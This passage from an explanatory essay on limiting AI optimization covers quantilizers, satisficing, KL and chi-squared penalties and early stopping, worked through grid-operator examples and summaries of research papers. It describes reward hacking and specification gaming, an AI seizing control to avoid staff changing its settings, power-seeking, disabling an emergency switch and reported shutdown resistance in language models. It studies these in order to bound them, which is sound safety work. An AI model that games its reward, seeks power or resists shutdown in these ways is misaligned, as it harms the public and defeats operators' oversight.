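No other selection method achieves a higher average score than the quantilizer under the same limit on worst-case harm. If a method makes some plan t times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and that plan carries all the harm, then the method multiplies expected harm by t. A designer who wants a multiplier of at most 1/q must therefore keep every plan's probability to at most 1/q times its base probability. The quantilizer gets the highest average score under that limit because it raises the top-scoring plans to the maximum probability allowed and never chooses the others. Best-of-n sampling makes a plan at most n times as likely, so the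 best of 10 draws has the same worst-case multiplier as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. But the best of 10 outranks 91 per cent of the base distribution on average, while the quantilizer's pick outranks 95 per cent.

A limit on KL divergence alone gives much weaker protection than quantilizing, because KL divergence is an average over plans, and a rare plan can become enormously more likely without raising it much. If a catastrophe has a base probability of 1 in a billion, one bit of quantilizing raises it to at most 2 in a billion. A method limited only by one bit of KL divergence could raise it to about 4 per cent. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines this weakness for proxies whose errors have heavy tails.

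### The miss rate that a boundary can afford

Taylor's theorem does not mention catastrophe boundaries. The following arithmetic applies it to one and is not a published result.

Suppose a share p of the plans in the base distribution are catastrophic. The operator's boundary excludes most of them but has a miss rate of m, meaning that it fails to exclude a share m of the catastrophic plans. The AI discards everything the boundary excludes and quantilizes the rest. The catastrophic plans that got through make up about mp of what remains, provided that the boundary doesn't also exclude a large share of harmless plans. Now count the harm of a catastrophic plan as 1 and that of any other plan as 0, so that expected harm is the chance of a catastrophe. By the theorem, this chance is at most mp/q. An operator who will tolerate a risk of e can therefore accept any boundary with

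m ≤ eq/p.

Say that 1 in 1,000 of the base plans is catastrophic and the operator tolerates a risk of 1 in a million.

| Selection (bits) | q | Allowed miss rate, worst case | Allowed miss rate if score and catastrophe are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3.3 | 1/10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | about 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | about 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |

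In the worst case, each further bit of selection halves the miss rate the operator can accept. The base distribution matters just as much. If only 1 in a billion of the engineers' plans were catastrophic, the operator could apply almost 10 bits of selection with no boundary.

In the worst case, every catastrophic plan that the boundary misses also scores in the top fraction q. In general, if a share f of them does, the risk is mpf/q. If the proxy score is unrelated to catastrophe, f equals q, and the risk stays at mp however hard the system searches. If catastrophic plans tend to score badly, f is smaller than q, and a harder search is safer. Many disasters on a power grid score badly because they cause outages, so a search for fewer outage minutes steers away from them even without the boundary.

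The forecaster who was never tested on catastrophic plans falls between these cases. At 9.5 bits, 16 per cent of the catastrophic plans reached the required score, so 1 in 8,500 of the selected plans was catastrophic, compared with a worst case of about 1 in 1,350. The share reaching the required score rises if the boundary mostly catches catastrophic plans that would have scored badly anyway. For example, if an AI is minimizing outages, a boundary that forbids blacking out a city adds little protection, because those plans already score badly.

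*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) sets up the same problem for language models. The system draws N outputs and picks the one with the highest learned reward among those that pass a learned safety check. Neither the reward nor the check is exact. Safety hacking occurs when the chosen output passes the check but breaks the true safety constraint. How often this happens depends on how likely the base model is to produce such outputs and how high their learned reward can go, which correspond to mp and f. If no output passes, the system may abstain, which does not count as safety hacking. The grid operator's AI could likewise leave the grid as it is when no plan passes.

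The operator also needs evidence that the miss rate is low enough. If a test finds no failures in n random trials, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, the operator would have to test the boundary on about 30,000 catastrophic plans typical of those the base distribution would produce, and the boundary would have to catch them all. A large team might write that many, though making them typical would be harder. For a search of 20 bits, the operator would need about 3 billion plans.

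### Setting q from the proxy's measured error

The miss-rate calculation requires the share of catastrophic plans, which is hard to estimate. Another approach is to measure how accurate the proxy is on ordinary plans and calculate q from that, so that better knowledge of value permits a stronger search.

Suppose the proxy score differs from true value by at most k on average over the base distribution. Overestimates are never negative and average at most k, so the theorem applies to them as a kind of harm, and they average at most k/q among the selected plans. The average true value of those plans is therefore at least their average score minus k/q. The designer can choose the q that makes this guarantee as high as possible. If even the best guarantee is worse than doing nothing, the system should do nothing.

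If the scores of the base plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2. The guarantee is then 1 − q/2 − k/q, which reaches its maximum of 1 − √(2k) at q = √(2k).

| Average error k | Best q | Selection (bits) | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.80 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.90 |
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.99 |

Here the average error must fall by a factor of four to justify each further bit. The factor depends on how much a harder search raises the score. If the scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the best q is k, and halving the error justifies another bit.

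A proposal from 2023 extends this to a proxy that knows how uncertain it is. For each plan x, the proxy gives a probability density φ over the values that the plan might have. The proxy is good if it gives a high density to the plan's true value V(x), so its error is −log φ(V(x)|x). Let B be an upper limit on the average of this error over the base distribution, and let C be a constant just large enough to keep the error plus C from ever being negative. The theorem then gives

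average of −log φ over selected plans + C ≤ (B + C)/q.

Many possible accounts of true value satisfy this inequality. The system picks the selection method with the highest average value under the worst of them. As B falls, fewer accounts satisfy the inequality, and the best method searches harder.

Suppose B + C is 0.05, with natural logarithms. At q = 0.1, the limit for the selected plans is 0.5, so the proxy's density at the true value is, on a geometric average, at least 61 per cent of its highest density. At 10 bits (q = 1/1024), the limit is 51, and the inequality barely constrains the true value. In the proposal's simulations, the best method was often a quantilizer, but sometimes the best method also left out the highest-scoring plans because the estimates of their value were too uncertain.

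*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes a related correction to best-of-n sampling, because a learned reward may match the true reward only on the model's typical outputs. Its method estimates how uncertain each output's reward is and subtracts a multiple of that estimate from the reward, so an unusual output needs a much higher reward to be chosen. This penalizes suspicious outputs individually, whereas q limits the search as a whole.

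All of these methods measure an error on ordinary plans and rely on it elsewhere, which requires several assumptions. The 2023 proposal assumes that each plan has a fixed true value between 0 and 1. Someone must also measure that value for a sample of plans that were not used to build the proxy, drawn from the same base distribution that the system will use. If these measurements share the proxy's errors, the measured error will be too small and the system will search too hard.

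The measurements can also overstate a classifier's error, because a proven upper limit on the error can be much higher than the error itself. For one classifier of handwritten digits, the proven limit was about 16 per cent and the estimated error was 1.8 per cent. If scores are evenly spread, an error estimate nine times too high makes q three times too large, which reduces the system's search by about 1.6 bits.

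A scale from 0 to 1 creates a worse problem for catastrophes. Suppose the proxy's only error is scoring a catastrophic plan as 1 when its true value is 0, and this plan has a base probability of 1 in a million. The average error is then 1 in a million, and with evenly spread scores the best q is about 0.0014. At that q, the chance of catastrophe could be as high as 1 in 1,400. This q still counts as best because the scale puts a catastrophe only as far below an average plan as the best plan is above it.

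If the designer instead gives the catastrophe a true value of −1,000,000, the average error rises to about 1, and no amount of selection gives a positive guarantee. Choosing q from the proxy's error therefore requires someone to decide how bad a catastrophe is compared with the benefits of ordinary work. This judgment takes much less knowledge of values than a rich value target does, but a list of forbidden outcomes does not include it.

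### Hidden benefits

Taylor's theorem covers only harm that can't be negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked what happens to the guarantee when the proxy leaves out benefits as well as harms. In this model, true value is the sum of an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which nobody did. Human demonstrations serve as the base distribution. The system's only information about the implicit reward is that it averages at least −k over these demonstrations. The reasoning behind this bound is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions should still show it by example.

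The best strategy depends on the limits of the implicit reward.

| Implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Has an upper limit but no lower limit | Quantilizer |
| Has a lower limit but no upper limit | Maximizer or imitator, whichever guarantee is higher |
| Has no limits | Imitator |

If the implicit reward is at most c, the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average explicit reward minus k/q minus c(1 − q)/q. The last term is needed because hidden benefits in some plans can offset hidden harms in others when averaged. Suppose 90 per cent of engineers' plans have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 10 per cent have a hidden harm of 9. The average hidden effect is zero, so the engineers' record looks harmless. But a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might pick only from the harmful tenth and lose 9 every time, which is the largest loss the formula allows for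 k = 0, c = 1 and q = 0.1.

If hidden benefits have no upper limit, the benefits of some plans can conceal any amount of harm in others. Only pure imitation is sure to preserve this balance of benefit and harm, because any other strategy makes some plan more likely and another less likely. The plan that becomes more likely may have an enormous hidden harm, and the one that becomes less likely may have a hidden benefit just large enough to offset that harm in the demonstrations. The strategy's expected loss can therefore be arbitrarily large.

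When the implicit reward can't be lower than −c, the maximizer loses at most c relative to its score. Maximizing is then the better choice if c is small compared with the score to be gained. If c represents a national disaster, the maximizer's guarantee is useless, and the imitator's is better.

Carey's objection doesn't affect the miss-rate calculation, which counts only catastrophic plans and doesn't subtract benefits elsewhere from that count. The objection does apply if an operator wants a guarantee about total value, including the good the grid does.

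Carey also shows why random choice is essential. The theorem doesn't limit the harm if a system might pick a plan with zero base probability, and when the possible plans form a continuum, every individual plan has zero base probability. A system that always picks a single best plan then has no guarantee, even if its score penalizes departures from the demonstrations. Many methods that combine imitation with optimization choose plans this way.

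### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested quantilizers in modified versions of three games whose explicit reward differs from true performance. In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line on a hill, but the explicit reward is for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated robot has to move forward without falling, but the explicit reward is for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the explicit reward is the game score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, and the true score deducts points for doing this.

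Carey used 901 human attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball as demonstrations. The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to imitate only the top fraction of attempts, ranked by explicit reward. Carey compared them with a network that imitated all the attempts and with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the explicit reward.

The maximizers earned high explicit rewards but performed badly in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers beat the maximizers in every game. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than the plain imitator, while those with larger q did about the same as the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

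This is almost the reverse of what the theory predicts. Of the three, only Video Pinball has an upper limit on the implicit reward, so the quantilizer has a guarantee only there. Carey points out that the theorem is about exact selection, whereas the networks saw only a sample of the base distribution and only approximated the top fraction. The samples were also small. The top 1 per cent is about 38 attempts in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, so a network could easily learn too little from them.

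The experiment is good evidence that a cap on search can avoid the failures of a maximizer, but weak evidence that quantilizing is better than not optimizing at all. It didn't test a catastrophe boundary. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

### Many choices in a row

The multiplier 1/q applies to a single choice. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the grid shows why.

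Suppose one in ten of the engineers' weekly plans removes some accounts from the customer register, usually because the houses are empty. These plans have the best forecasts, so an AI that quantilizes each week with q = 0.1 picks one of them every time. Choosing such a plan in any single week is ordinary, but after a year the AI has removed thousands of customers who still live in their houses. If the engineers' weekly choices were independent, the probability that they would choose such a plan 52 weeks in a row would be 1 in 10⁵².

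Over T choices, the probability of a given sequence can rise by a factor of up to (1/q)ᵀ, so the bits from each choice add together. A system that exerts one bit a day exerts 30 bits in a month. If the operator measures both catastrophes and tolerable risk per month, with the same figures as before, the allowed miss rate is about 1 in a trillion.

The multiplier stays at 1/q if the harm from each choice depends only on that choice and the total harm is the sum of these, a case Taylor considered. This assumption fits small, separate harms, such as the cost of a badly chosen cable, but catastrophes often build up over many steps that are each harmless on their own.

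A designer could instead quantilize over whole years of plans, with a single limit on bits for the entire sequence. The AI would pick each week's plan according to how often it occurs among the sequences in the top fraction that match what the AI has already done. This restores the guarantee, but 10 bits spread over 52 weeks is about 0.19 bits a week, which leaves little room to improve on the engineers. The designer also needs a base distribution over whole years, and the engineers have produced far fewer full-year sequences than weekly plans.

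If harm depends on the state of the grid at each moment and adds up over time, the designer can instead cap how much more often the AI brings about each state than the engineers would. Engineers almost never produce a register with most of its customers missing, so this cap would stop the yearlong purge but still allow an occasional week of it. For a finite model of the grid, a computer can find the best strategy under this cap in a reasonable time. But the AI must know how each action changes the grid, and its description of the state must include whatever makes the state harmful.

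### How much harm the base distribution already contains

The guarantee multiplies the harm in the base distribution, so a loose estimate of that harm gives a loose guarantee. Suppose the operator's records contain 3,000 plans and no disasters. By the same rule as before, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 plans is catastrophic. Multiplying that by 1,024 for 10 bits of selection gives an upper limit of about 1 on the chance of catastrophe, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. The engineers' actual rate of catastrophic plans may be far lower than 1 in 1,000, but 3,000 plans are too few to establish that.

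Good performance can't be assured without some assumption of this kind, according to *when to use quantilization*. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a version of this for agents that learn from rewards. In its model, the observed reward in some states of the world is corrupt, meaning that it differs from the true reward. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. If any pattern of corruption is possible, then for every world there is another with the same observed rewards and opposite true rewards. The robot can't tell whether the shower reward or the reward for baking cakes is the corrupt one. Whatever strategy it follows, its worst-case shortfall from the best strategy is at least half as large as the worst strategy's.

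Everitt and colleagues therefore assume a limit on the number of corrupt states and find that a quantilizer may do well if states with high reward greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Suppose an agent can reach and stay in any of 10,000 states, of which at most 100 are corrupt and at least 1,000 have a true reward of 0.9 or more. A quantilizer picks at random among the states where it observes a reward of at least 0.9. At least 900 of these are not corrupt, so at most one in ten is corrupt, and the average true reward is at least 0.81. A maximizer could go straight to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and stay there.

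A related worry is that an ordinary plan, such as rerouting a power line, might do enormous good or harm through a long chain of accidents that nobody can foresee. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. It leaves open whether quantilizers, or some variant, can fix this.

### Where the base distribution comes from

In practice, the base distribution is likely to be a model that imitates people, and a model can make mistakes that people don't. If the model has a 1 in a million chance of writing a plan that no engineer would write, 10 bits of selection can raise that chance to about 1 in 1,000. The engineers' safety record isn't evidence about whether such plans are safe.

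An imitator can also be too accurate for a quantilizer to be useful. If it can predict almost exactly what a particular engineer will do, it puts nearly all its probability on one plan, which leaves the quantilizer little to choose between. Selection helps only if the plans vary, and that variation could come from differences between engineers or from a request for many different drafts.

Whatever its source, the base distribution has to contain enough good plans. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 solves the outage problem honestly, 1 in a million cheats and scores even higher, and the rest score lower. With q = 1/1,000, the system picks an honest solution 99.9 per cent of the time. Now suppose the problem is harder, so that honest solutions are 1 in a million and cheats are 1 in 10,000. Honest solutions then make up at most about 1 per cent of the picks at any value of q, because increasing q mostly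 adds plans that solve nothing and reducing it leaves only cheats. A cap on search therefore makes a rough boundary tolerable only for tasks that people, or whatever the AI imitates, could already do reasonably often.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a trusted mentor in place of a base distribution. Its idealized agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers it possible that some action will bring a large negative reward. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has a lot to lose, so it avoids novel schemes that might plausibly go wrong. If its predicted value drops below a fixed threshold, the mentor takes control. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own optimizing never triggers an event with a sufficiently short description before a mentor has.

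A guarantee of this form covers every catastrophe that is simple to describe, even if nobody has described it. It does not cover catastrophes that take a long description to pick out, or types of catastrophe that a mentor has already caused. The agent also learns from the mentor, and Ebtekar and Cohen prove that its average shortfall from the best mentor shrinks towards zero over time.

One critic of quantilizers argues that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does about as well as a perfect maximizer that can output only n bits. If the base distribution contains enough short programs, any particular n-bit strategy has a base probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer of about that strength does at least as well as the best such strategy. Conversely, a computer can generate a long pseudorandom list of strategies, and one in the top 2⁻ⁿ fraction will probably appear within a small multiple of 2ⁿ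 entries. Naming its position takes about n bits, so a maximizer with slightly more than n bits of output can select it. Safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's outputs and found this unsatisfactory, so the critic considers quantilizers a failure too.

The argument holds for a base distribution rich in computer programs, where 20 bits may be enough to specify a short program that does something drastic. But if the base distribution consists of engineers' plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 corresponds to a maximizer that uses two bits to choose among four engineers' drafts. If the drafts are independent, any harmful plan is at most four times as likely as it would be with a single draft.

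## Satisficing and other limits on search, and where they fail

The oldest alternative to quantilizing for weakening a search is satisficing. The term comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it in the 1950s for settling on an option that is good enough instead of comparing every option. A satisficer accepts any plan whose score passes a set threshold. For example, the grid operator might accept any plan that saves at least 5 outage minutes per customer.

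### What a threshold leaves open

A satisficing threshold separates acceptable plans from unacceptable ones. Some other process has to choose among the acceptable plans, and the safety of the result depends mostly on how it chooses.

| How the system picks | What this amounts to |
|---|---|
| Draws engineers' plans until one passes | A quantilizer, with q equal to the share of engineers' plans that pass |
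| Picks evenly among all possible plans that pass | Mostly plans that no engineer would write |
| Takes the first passing plan that its search finds | Depends on the order of the search |
| Takes the highest-scoring plan | A maximizer |

Only the first method comes with the quantilizer's guarantee, and even then the threshold controls the strength of the search indirectly, so a threshold that sounds modest can require a very hard search. If one in a thousand engineers' plans saves 5 minutes, asking for 5 minutes applies about 10 bits of optimization. Asking for 20 minutes, which perhaps one plan in a billion is forecast to save, applies about 30 bits, and the few plans that pass probably have badly wrong forecasts.

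Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a satisficer may also build a maximizer or become one. Suppose a plan is to write a program that minimizes outage minutes by any means and give it control of the grid. The plan's forecast saving is far above the required 5 minutes, so it passes, and nothing in the satisficer's rule counts against it. A system that draws on engineers' plans would rarely come across this one, but a system that tries short plans first might find it early, because "hand the problem to an optimizer" takes fewer words than a schedule of repairs. The argument shows that a satisficer has no reason to avoid maximizing, but not that it will maximize.

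It also matters whether the threshold applies to the average score or to the chance of success. A system that accepts an average saving of 5 minutes can stop at an ordinary plan. A system that tries to maximize its chance of saving 5 minutes can always do a little more, such as adding sensors, stockpiling spares, or preventing staff from changing its settings. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work for the similar point that any behaviour that makes maximal long-term reward nearly certain must include extensive control over threats to the system, including threats from people.

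### Power without maximizing

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that many rules weaker than maximizing still favour outcomes that keep options open. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the player turns left, a ghost kills him. If he turns right, he survives and can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways.

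| Rule | Cases that favour survival | Ties | Cases that favour death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficer with a threshold of 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. It never favours death, and it favours survival whenever death is the outcome worth 0. In general, if the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, for every case in which a decision rule favours the smaller set, there are at least n in which it favours the larger. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for maximizers, minimizers, satisficers, best-of-n sampling and quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. They call such rules retargetable, because a change in the values can redirect the choice from one set of outcomes to another.

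Averaged over the six cases, the maximizer and the satisficer both survive two times in three, and so does a player who ignores the values and picks an outcome at random. Any rule that uses only the values must give the same average, because each outcome takes each value equally often. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a satisficer to a maximizer, but it also doesn't show that either favors power more than the number of outcomes it makes available would explain.

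For the same reason, the theorem does not apply to a quantilizer based on engineers' plans. A uniform base distribution gives a thousand strange ways of running a grid without staff a thousand times the weight of a single plan, whereas the engineers' distribution weights them by how often engineers choose them, which is almost never.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes theorems of this kind in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He concentrates on an earlier theorem about maximizers, which Turner and Tadepalli extended, and replies to their paper directly on one point. They speculate that advanced training would give systems internal goals that a change of reward could redirect towards power. Thorstad answers that this goes well beyond the formal results and needs a separate argument.

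He also objects to reasoning from the number of possible goals. Someone who meets an old lady can help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these acts make helping her the wrong choice, but that is no evidence that a moderately decent person will harm her. The risk depends on which values the designers actually give the system, and the theorems assume almost nothing about designers.

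Thorstad's Dreamland example replaces the single state in which a system is switched off with a large network of harmless states that the system can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. The earlier theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If a sophisticated system would see that Dreamland is much the same as being switched off, counting states is a poor guide to what it will do. If it would not, designers have an easy way to keep it harmless.

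These objections seriously weaken the theorem as a forecast, but they are much less help to an operator who hopes that satisficing will make a thin boundary safe. That operator needs a reason to expect that the plan picked from the acceptable ones is harmless, and the threshold doesn't provide one. The reason would have to come either from the values that Thorstad expects designers to choose well, which brings back the rich value target, or from a base distribution.

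### Aspirations with an upper end

Adding an upper limit to the threshold can fill part of the gap. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an algorithm that pursues an aspiration, a range of acceptable values, instead of the highest value it can reach. With one criterion, the system calculates the lowest and highest averages it could achieve from its current position, and the aspiration is an interval between them. For each action, it shifts the aspiration up or down, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit what that action can still lead to.

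Suppose the grid operator wants to save between 4 and 5 minutes.

| Action | Savings it can lead to | Adjusted aspiration |
|---|---|---|
| Trim trees | 2 to 6 | 4 to 5 |
| Refuse to connect new homes | 6 to 10 | 6 to 7 |
| Do nothing | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

Trimming trees meets the aspiration directly. A lottery that refuses new connections 68 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing also meets it, since its average saving lies between 4.08 and 4.92. Like a plain threshold, the aspiration doesn't distinguish between the two, although trimming is ordinary maintenance and the lottery probably leaves somebody's new house without power.

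The ceiling helps against extremal Goodhart. A plan forecast to save 50 minutes is now as unacceptable as one that saves nothing, so a grossly inflated forecast no longer gets a plan chosen. The ceiling also blocks the simplest version of Armstrong's plan, because an unlimited maximizer would overshoot it. But a plan with an acceptable average can still carry a small chance of an extreme outcome, and a second program told to save exactly 4.5 minutes would still pass.

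Extra criteria, such as hospital supply or the number of staff on duty, would narrow the choice further. Each one requires more knowledge about value, though a range that people would tolerate is easier to state than an exact exchange rate between hospital supply and outage minutes. With a single criterion, a different rule for setting later aspirations makes the algorithm behave like a quantilizer, but that rule doesn't work for several criteria at once.

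### Stopping early

Machine learning engineers often limit a search by ending it before the score reaches its maximum. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically when this helps. In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy, a rule for acting in each situation, by trial and error. Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counted for less. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's total reward depends only on how far its point lies in that direction.

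Suppose the directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by 30 degrees. A search that starts inside the solid moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises true reward, until it hits a face and has to slide along it. If the face deflects the search by 50 degrees, its new direction is at most 80 degrees from the true reward's, so true reward can't fall. If the face deflects it by 70 degrees, the difference could be 100 degrees, and each further step might lower true reward. The proxy rises more slowly with each face the search meets, because the path bends further from the proxy's direction.

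This gives a stopping rule. Let θ be the largest angle by which the proxy could differ from the true reward. The designer stops the search when the proxy's rate of gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its rate in open space. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is half the open-space rate. If θ is 10 degrees, it is 17 per cent, and the search can continue through deflections of up to 80 degrees. A more accurate proxy therefore permits more optimization, as it did when the designer set q from the proxy's measured error.

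Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated worlds, including grids, randomly generated worlds and branching trees. They built proxies by blending each true reward with an unrelated one in varying proportions. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the world's type and size, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle might fall.

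The guarantee fails if θ is set too small, and the result can then be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of true reward. That estimate must be very precise when catastrophes are possible. Suppose a disaster counts 1,000 times as much as a unit of ordinary work, with the two represented as perpendicular axes. Turning the reward's direction by 0.06 degrees can make ordinary work worthless, and turning it further makes that work harmful. A designer who isn't sure of the direction to within 0.06 degrees would have to stop before the system did any work that didn't also reduce the risk of disaster. Early stopping is therefore much better suited to proxies that are somewhat wrong about ordinary matters than to a boundary with a gap in it.

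Neth describes a looser version, called chill optimization, for people who can't estimate an angle. The operator builds the best proxy available, optimizes it, stops if true value starts to fall, and then looks for a better proxy and begins again. The operator only has to notice whether things are getting better or worse, without measuring true value or knowing which features the proxy lacks.

The weakness is delay, as with a floor that staff control. In the earlier grid example, true value went from 6.00 to 6.58, then to 6.00, 5.17 and 4.25 as the search took supply from the villages. An operator who sees each change at once stops after the first drop, at 6.00, with no overall loss. If reports arrive one step late, the operator stops at 5.17. If they arrive two steps late, the operator stops at 4.25, where the search would have ended anyway.

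Neth adds that true value may fall for other reasons, such as a natural disaster, so the operator also has to work out the cause. Laws or institutions may give people reasons to keep using a proxy even when they know it is failing. The system must also let people switch it off. Neth finds some evidence that current language models resist being switched off, although it is unclear how much of this is role-play, and thinks the problem is still more tractable than writing a perfect proxy. For slow harms, such a system needs only a basic account of value, since people supply the rest as they go, but this does not protect against a catastrophe that happens in one step.

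### Penalties for leaving a base policy

The usual limit on language models is a penalty for moving away from a base policy, the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof that a KL penalty reweights the base policy's outputs exponentially by score. Outputs that the base policy never produces stay impossible, but a quantilizer also caps the increase in any output's probability at a factor of 1/q.

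*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that when errors in the score have light tails, loosening the penalty leads to policies with arbitrarily high true value. When the errors have heavy tails, some policies get arbitrarily high scores with no more true value than the base model.

In the earlier power-law example, an error exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)³. Suppose the system puts a small probability on plans with very large errors and otherwise behaves as before, so that its average score rises by at least 1.

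| Error exploited | Base probability of such plans | New probability | KL divergence (bits) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.22 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.028 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 or more | 1 in a quadrillion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0035 | 10,000,000 |

The further out the system searches, the smaller the KL penalty for the same gain in score. The plans it finds there hardly change true value if they are merely useless, but true value can collapse if they are catastrophic.

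*Catastrophic Goodhart* also reports a search for outputs that get extreme scores from existing reward models, which are networks trained on human judgements to score an AI's outputs. These models' errors looked light-tailed, which is reassuring, but the paper warns that later sources of reward may differ because heavy tails are common in the world.

The last column shows a different distance, the chi-squared divergence, which averages how many times more likely each plan has become and subtracts 1. It grows as the system looks further out. It also limits the damage directly, because if the score's errors have standard deviation σ under the base policy, a system with a chi-squared divergence of D can raise the average error by at most σ√D. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan favour this distance, and recommend applying it to how often a policy visits each state instead of to its individual actions.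 An AI that words every work order differently from the engineers has moved far in its actions but done no harm, while one that slightly changes a few decisions each week may leave the grid unrecognizable by the end of the year.

Total variation distance is a worse limit than KL divergence because it measures how much probability has moved but not where it went. A system allowed to move 1 per cent of the probability can put all of it on the highest-scoring plan, even one that the engineers would never write. Cohen and colleagues prove that under this limit, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximize the score, however trustworthy the base policy is.

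### When the base policy is only a model of people

A model of the engineers may do things they never would, a problem already noted for quantilizers, and no choice of distance measure solves it by itself. Cohen and colleagues trace the problem to new situations, where the model must assign some probability to a range of actions because it is uncertain what the engineers would do.

Suppose engineers never disable the emergency switch, but a model that imitates them very well is unsure of this and gives disabling it a 1 in 1,000 chance. An AI that also disables the switch once in 1,000 times has zero divergence from the model, but infinite divergence from the engineers, because it does something they never do. So the AI can be far from the engineers even when both are close to the model.

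The main theorem shows that this is much worse for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter hypotheses more weight. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, then predicts that people will pursue the highest score. For example, the second hypothesis might be "Act like an engineer, but from the first day of 2040 do whatever minimizes recorded outages." No record from before 2040 is evidence against it. If the extra instruction takes 30 bits to write, the imitator gives this behaviour at least 2^-30 of its belief, or about 1 in a billion. An AI can then follow it for the rest of its existence with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 30 bits.

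More training data hardly helps. As data accumulates, some simple events that had never happened do happen, so the simplest event that still hasn't happened takes slightly longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

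Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, because real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student, played by the base model. A second model scored how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent had a KL divergence budget of either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) for the whole conversation.

The agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and a blank reply scored 0.5 out of 1, higher than many real conversations. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few blank turns, because after those the base model gave further silence a high probability. Under a 10-nat KL limit, an agent can make an output certain only if the base model gives it a probability of at least about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent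 when a student says "I didn't want to bother you."

Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 85 per cent of cases and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent. Longer conversations with the same total budget were no closer to normal, and the 20-nat agent was silent in a larger share of its turns. A budget that looks tiny per word can therefore be enough to change behaviour permanently. The experiment confirms that a score-seeking agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show, but not the claim about high-scoring strategies in general, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its score and the only harm was bad teaching.

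The proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any reasonably plausible hypothesis about the engineers' behaviour. Suppose one hypothesis gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The imitator uses 0.5, 0.4 and 0, and asks a person for help the remaining 10 per cent of the time. If the true account of the engineers is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the engineers would, so an AI within a given KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the engineers. Requests for help become rare over time. However, the exact method is impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues know of no approximation that they would trust where a catastrophe is possible.

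### What a cap costs

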